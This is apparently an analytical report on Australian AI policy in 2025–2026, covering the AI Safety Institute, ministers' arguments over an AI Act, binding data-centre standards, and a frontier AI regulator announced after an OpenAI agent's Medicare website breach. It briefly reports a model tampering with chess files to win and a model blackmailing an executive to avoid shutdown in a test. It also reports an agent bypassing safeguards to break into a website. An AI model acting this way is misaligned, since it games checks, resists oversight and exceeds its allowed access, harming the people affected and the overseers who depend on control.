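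The institute opened around June 2026, later than the "early 2026" Ayres had promised. Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, heads it. Some of her staff had worked at Google DeepMind or the British institute. Charlton announced that the safety scientist Paul Salmon would lead its research in that field. On the day of the Plan's release, Salmon had called the retreat from comprehensive risk controls "disappointing" and said existing frameworks were not fit for purpose.

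In early July, Charlton said the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners, though he did not name the models or give any results. The institute had signed agreements in May to share testing methods with its British and Canadian counterparts. Its *About us* page also mentions memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies. Australian researchers have taken part in joint international tests of how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud.

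CSIRO was leading research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), particularly on how humans can check very capable systems. A second project, with the Gradient Institute, was studying what happens when many AI agents interact. For example, one company's purchasing agent might negotiate with thousands of suppliers' agents, and a false message could spread between them. Charlton compared the problem to a traffic jam in which every driver has obeyed the rules. This is an awkward case for the existing-laws approach because there may be no single business at fault and no regulator able to see the whole system.

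### Charlton's argument about trust

Charlton is junior to Ayres but has given the fullest public defence of the policy. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, calls him the government's chief champion of AI. In his *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium* in early 2026, Charlton told the Human Technology Institute, a university research centre, why there was no single AI Act or AI authority.

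Charlton's first reason extended Ayres's worry about responsibility. He argued that AI will affect every part of government, so a central authority would overlap with every other regulator. The others might duplicate its work or, worse, decide that AI was no longer their problem. The government wanted each regulator to treat AI as part of its normal job.

The second reason was speed. Charlton said an AI Act "could be out of date the moment it gets passed", while an institute could keep learning. He had said in November that any rules made then would be out of date within a year. This is a good argument against writing today's technology into law, but a weaker one against an Act, because Parliament can set general duties and leave the details to regulations. Husic's department had defined high-risk AI by principles because it expected a list to become outdated. An AI Act could also use broad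 terms, like the existing laws Charlton preferred. Many of those were much older than any AI Act would be, but he thought they could still be applied to AI because they were technology-neutral.

Charlton's larger theme was trust. In *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, around June 2026, he cited a survey of 47 countries in which only 30 per cent of Australians thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. He thought Australians suspected that foreign companies would take the gains and leave them with the costs. He did not blame timidity about technology, since Australians had taken up smartphones and online banking quickly. He therefore argued that protecting the public would help the industry grow. In August he told Middleton that safety and opportunity were "fused" and that the government would "succeed in both or succeed in neither".

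Husic had used the same argument about trust to call for binding rules, while Charlton used it to defend a plan without them.

Charlton's main example was data centres. The Data Centre Expectations asked developers to bring new renewable power, pay their full share of grid costs, consult local communities and avoid straining water supplies. Charlton said opposition in the United States had blocked an estimated $18 billion of projects, and residents of Lane Cove West in Sydney were already worried about a cluster near their homes and a school. Some people had told him the terms would deter investors. He answered that "the rules" would make investment last, and he described the expectations as regulation. They were not binding, which Husic complained about. Charlton said most states had backed similar principles on energy, and governments were still working out how to apply them.

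Ayres and Charlton differ more in emphasis than in policy. Ayres usually starts with investment, industry and jobs, and treats safety as something the government must manage while pursuing them. Charlton more often starts with public confidence, and has discussed in much more detail what advanced AI might do. But Charlton also wants Australia to build AI instead of renting it from abroad, and he has quoted Ayres's warning that the biggest risk may be "being left behind". Timing and audience may explain some of the difference, since most of Ayres's statements cited here date from 2025 and Charlton gave his strongest warnings to safety researchers in mid-2026.

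In that speech, published as *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton divided AI risks into two "horizons". The near horizon covers familiar problems that existing regulators understand, such as unsafe medical devices, unfair automated decisions and harm to children. The far horizon covers AI that acts with little supervision, helps people make biological weapons or pursues goals its makers did not intend. He described a test in which a model playing chess against a stronger program altered the files recording the position so that its opponent resigned. In another test, a model running a fictional company's email blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of trials to stop him shutting it down. Charlton stressed that researchers had engineered the blackmail scenario and that nobody had seen this behaviour in the real world.

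He still defended the existing-laws approach, saying it meant "faster rules" from regulators who knew their sectors. That approach suits near-term risks well. He said governments must also respond to longer-term risks they "cannot yet fully evidence", because waiting for proof might mean acting too late. The Plan, however, mostly relied on regulators noticing a harm or a gap and then asking for a change in the law.

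Charlton also compared AI with aircraft, which cannot fly without a certificate of airworthiness, and said Australia should not let unaligned systems into critical infrastructure. The institute could test such a system and warn about it, but had no power to keep it out. Husic's tenth guardrail, the conformity assessment before release, had been the closest thing in Australian AI policy to an airworthiness certificate, but the government had dropped it seven months earlier.

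## The return to mandatory rules in 2026 and the points still in dispute

Albanese announced the first binding rules at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. The government would make the Data Centre Expectations, published in March, "clear, consistent and mandatory" as part of a set of Australian Standards for AI. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) said the next generation of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and pay for any extra water infrastructure. He also promised that writers, musicians, artists and journalists would control whether AI companies could use their work, and at what price. He planned to seek the states' agreement in August and bring a bill to parliament early in 2027.

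On the same day, he set up the Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the design of the standards and the work of other ministers. He said the government had so far dealt with AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", and now needed a coordinated approach like the one governments took to civil aviation in the 1920s. AAP's *Getting this right Labor unveils blueprint for AI* described the speech as a shift away from light-touch regulation.

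The next morning, in *Interview on ABC AM with Melissa Clarke*, Ayres described a much smaller change, calling the standards a "steady evolution" of what the government was already doing. When Clarke asked whether the standards would extend to AI's effects on users, workplaces and schools, he said each minister would remain responsible for those questions, as the National AI Plan had set out. The government therefore continued to rely on existing laws after the July speech for almost everything except data centres and copyright.

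On the day of the speech, ABC presenter Patricia Karvelas asked Ayres whether Husic had been right, since the government now seemed to be following his approach. In *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*, Ayres did not say yes or no, but replied that the Prime Minister had announced "Australian standards, for large data centres", and then listed the government's work since the middle of 2025. The only part of Husic's record he mentioned was the National AI Centre, which encourages businesses to adopt AI. Ayres had a fair point in July, because rules about power and water had little to do with the mandatory guardrails, but it became harder to make after November.

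### The Medicare breach and the new regulator

On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into a public website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the model had bypassed its safeguards during training. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. McGuirk's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response, and that Albanese told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had taken too long. Albanese acknowledged that the direct damage was minor, and the information the agent took has since become public.

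The government ordered departments to check their outdated computer systems and commissioned a rapid review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the Prime Minister's department ran the review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose website the agent had entered. Some reviewers were therefore assessing their own agencies. The government has published the recommendations but not the full report, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

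On 6 November Ayres took an additional role in the Prime Minister's department. Four days later Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The companies would have to identify and manage serious risks, keep their models secure throughout development and use, allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. Reportable incidents would include "misaligned behaviour", when a model acts against its developer's intentions. Mills counts six obligations and expects the bill in early 2027. The government has promised "significant penalties" but has not specified their size.

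Accepting the recommendations did not commit the government to adopting every measure in them. Some measures, including mandatory reporting and criminal penalties for egregious breaches, were only things for it to "consider", according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Albanese has since promised mandatory reporting, but criminal penalties are still under study.

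Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the boldest of these options, a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Tony Burke, the Home Affairs minister, said no one should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under the offence, prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions, without having to show that anyone there had wanted the model to break into a website.

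### How the November duties compare with the guardrails

| | Mandatory guardrails, September 2024 | Frontier AI obligations, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI in any industry, including general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia |
| **What they must do** | Ten duties, including testing, human control, disclosure to affected people, complaints and a conformity assessment | Manage serious risks, maintain security, allow independent evaluation and report incidents to the government |
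| **Who enforces** | Undecided: existing regulators or a new AI regulator | A new AI safety regulator, with the AI Safety Institute evaluating models |
| **Legal status** | Consultation proposal, dropped in December 2025 | Government commitment, with a bill expected in early 2027 |

The guardrails would have imposed several duties on the supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with software. The November plan imposes none on the chain, or on the company that sold it the software unless that company also builds frontier models. Even if the software ran on a frontier model, the announced duties, which concern serious risks and security incidents, would not require anyone to tell applicants about the software or hear their complaints.

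For frontier AI companies, though, the November plan is stricter than the 2024 paper in two ways. It would require independent evaluation, whereas the 2024 paper left open whether developers could assess their own compliance. It would also require the companies to report incidents to the government, whereas the 2024 paper called for businesses to report serious failures to a model's developer.

The evaluations would give the AI Safety Institute a role in enforcement, but it will need staff to carry them out. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan and how anyone would know they were capable of the job. The institute is also part of the industry department, which is trying to attract investment from some of the companies whose models the institute would evaluate.

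The new regulator is in only a fairly small conflict with Charlton's warning that a central AI authority would overlap with every other regulator, since it would supervise a handful of companies and leave banks, hospitals and employers to their current regulators. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) strongly welcomed the announcement in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, although the proposed duties do not give workers the say over AI in their workplaces that unions had asked for.

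### Whether existing laws are enough

Husic and Ayres had argued about the guardrails in June 2026 on *Four Corners*, the ABC's investigative television program. ABC News reported Ayres's view that existing legislation gave people enough protection if properly enforced. Husic said the government had made a "180-degree turn", from recognising the risk to "a hands-off approach".

Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner now at the Human Technology Institute, disputed the praise in the government's National AI Plan for Australia's "robust privacy protections". He called privacy law "dangerously out of date", because most of it was older than the internet. He thought updating it was probably the biggest single step the government could take to stop AI from being used to turn people's personal information against them.

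Santow's criticism weakens Ayres's claim that the laws are adequate, but Santow proposes amending an existing Act, which is the method Ayres prefers. The criticism is also awkward for Husic, because his AI Act might not have fixed the problem with privacy law.

The Medicare breach is better evidence of a gap. According to McGuirk, it was still unclear in November whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Albanese said the law sometimes had to catch up. Several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI's prosecution. Information Age reported that Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically committed a crime.

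Ayres could reasonably say that his approach worked, because the government promised in the Plan to intervene if existing laws proved inadequate, and it did so once a gap appeared. But his approach depends on someone noticing the gap. The government learned of this one because OpenAI reported it, three months late, and a less forthcoming company might not have reported it at all. The bill will come more than six months after the breach.

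However, the breach of a government website shows little about how existing laws apply to everyday uses of AI, such as whether discrimination law protects a job applicant. In August parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose tasks include reviewing whether existing laws are adequate, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The best way to settle the question would be to take specific harms one at a time and ask whether the victim could find out, complain and win. If the gaps differ from Act to Act, amendments should be enough, but if many Acts share the same gap, such as the lack of any duty to test a system before using it, Husic's case for a single law is much stronger.

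### Whether an Act would date too quickly

Ayres told *Four Corners* that he was "yet to be persuaded" that an Act developed in 2026 would meet "the challenges of 2027, let alone 2030". Some evidence supported his doubt. Husic's department wrote its guardrails in 2024, when the usual worry was a flawed product reaching customers, so the main checks came before release. The model that entered the Medicare website was still in training, so a conformity assessment before release would have come too late, though the duty to manage risks throughout a system's life might have applied.

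Santow's complaint about privacy law also supports Ayres's argument, because it shows how long parliament can leave a law out of date. But nobody concludes from this that Australia would be better off without a privacy law. An outdated AI Act would at least give regulators some powers while they waited for better ones.

As with Charlton's objection, an Act could avoid much of this problem by leaving the details to regulations. In July, Albanese similarly said the government would not try to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk" and wanted the flexibility to keep up with change. A duty to report incidents quickly, for example, does not depend on how a model works, so it could still make sense in 2030.

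Since November, Ayres's objection has also applied to his own government's bill. Australian government documents define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models of the day, according to McGuirk. This definition would not go out of date, but today's most capable model will be ordinary in a year or two and could then fall outside the rules while being just as dangerous. A fixed threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training, would keep that model covered but would need regular revision.

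The text of the bill should resolve much of this. If the regulator or a minister can update the definition and the testing requirements without returning to parliament, Ayres's objection is much weaker. If those details are in the Act itself, his objection may prove correct for his own legislation.

### Whether the government "blinked"

Husic's most serious accusation, made to *Four Corners*, was that the government had "blinked in the face of Donald Trump". He said Trump and Elon Musk were already attacking Australia over its social media laws, and prominent Americans had gone after the eSafety Commissioner, so the government decided to "duck that fight" over AI. Ayres said the change had nothing to do with the Trump administration. He pointed to the law limiting under-16s' access to social media as evidence that the government would regulate big technology companies when it needed to.

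Ayres and Husic both relied on the social media ban. Ayres saw it as evidence that the government would stand up to American pressure, while Husic saw it as the reason the government did not want a second argument. The dates weaken Ayres's example a little, because Albanese announced the ban in September 2024, before Trump returned to office. It shows that the government would keep an existing policy under pressure, but starting a new dispute with Trump already in the White House would have been harder.

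Husic's evidence is also thin. He was no longer in cabinet when the government dropped the guardrails. He may have heard about the decision from colleagues, but he did not cite a conversation or a document. The government also had reasons unrelated to Trump, including the Productivity Commission's advice, opposition within Labor and the hope of attracting investment. American pressure could have added to these without being decisive.

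The November announcement counts somewhat against Husic's theory, because most of the best-known frontier AI companies are American and Trump was still president. But after a breach of a Medicare website, Albanese could present the rules as a response to something an American company had done to Australia, which would not have been possible in December 2025.

Husic's claim is plausible but so far unproven. The best evidence would be cabinet papers or records of what American officials said to Australian ministers. Cabinet records normally stay closed for 20 years, so the dispute may last a long time unless someone leaks them or a former minister speaks more freely.

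### Whether binding rules deter investment

Two American companies made large promises to Australia in April 2026, four months after the government dropped the guardrails. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a memorandum of understanding with the government. Three weeks later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced a $25 billion investment, which he called the largest any company had ever made in Australia.

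The timing is only weak evidence that light regulation attracts investment. The companies came despite having seen the Data Centre Expectations, although these were not yet binding.

Companies have many other reasons to choose Australia. Santow told *Four Corners* that they look for huge amounts of energy and water, a stable country, and freedom from American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. Ayres mentioned safety, democracy, open space and clean energy. Neither man listed weak AI safety law as a reason. Energy may well be the tighter limit. Industry sources told the program that Anthropic wanted 5 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and eventually 20. Alan Finkel, a former chief scientist, said 20 gigawatts would mean increasing Australia's electricity output by about 60 per cent. Anthropic would not comment on the numbers.

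In July Albanese argued that binding rules could attract investors, because a single national framework would give them clearer requirements, faster approvals and a simpler way to prove compliance. This makes sense for a company building data centres in several states, which might otherwise negotiate separately with each government and council. But the Queensland government had already said it would not simply sign up, and without the states much of this benefit would disappear.

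In the same speech, Albanese also made the opposite argument, warning that Australia could lose the investment "altogether" if it tried to legislate for every risk. The two claims are compatible if investors dislike uncertainty and excessive detail more than obligations. Anthropic's reported position supports this. According to Computer Weekly, the company warned that its planned investments depended on clarity about copyright and its legal obligations.

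The evidence that a law deters investment is strongest for copyright. Scott Farquhar, who chairs the Tech Council of Australia, said that to train a model in Australia he would need a deal with "every single recording artist in the entire world". He was lobbying for a change in the law, so he had reason to exaggerate, but the cost he described is real. Ayres and Husic both oppose weakening copyright for AI companies, so both accept losing some investment to protect something they value more. Husic told *Four Corners* that "Big AI" wanted to "charge through" data, privacy, copyright and even tax laws.

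None of this shows how companies would react to safety duties. A data centre operator must pay for power wherever it builds, but a frontier AI company might delay releasing a new model in Australia if the evaluations took too long or the penalties were too high. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) described the government as "walking a tightrope" between punishing poor safety standards and keeping investors. The bill's penalties will be the first real test, especially if Anthropic and Microsoft see them before having to decide whether to go ahead with their plans.
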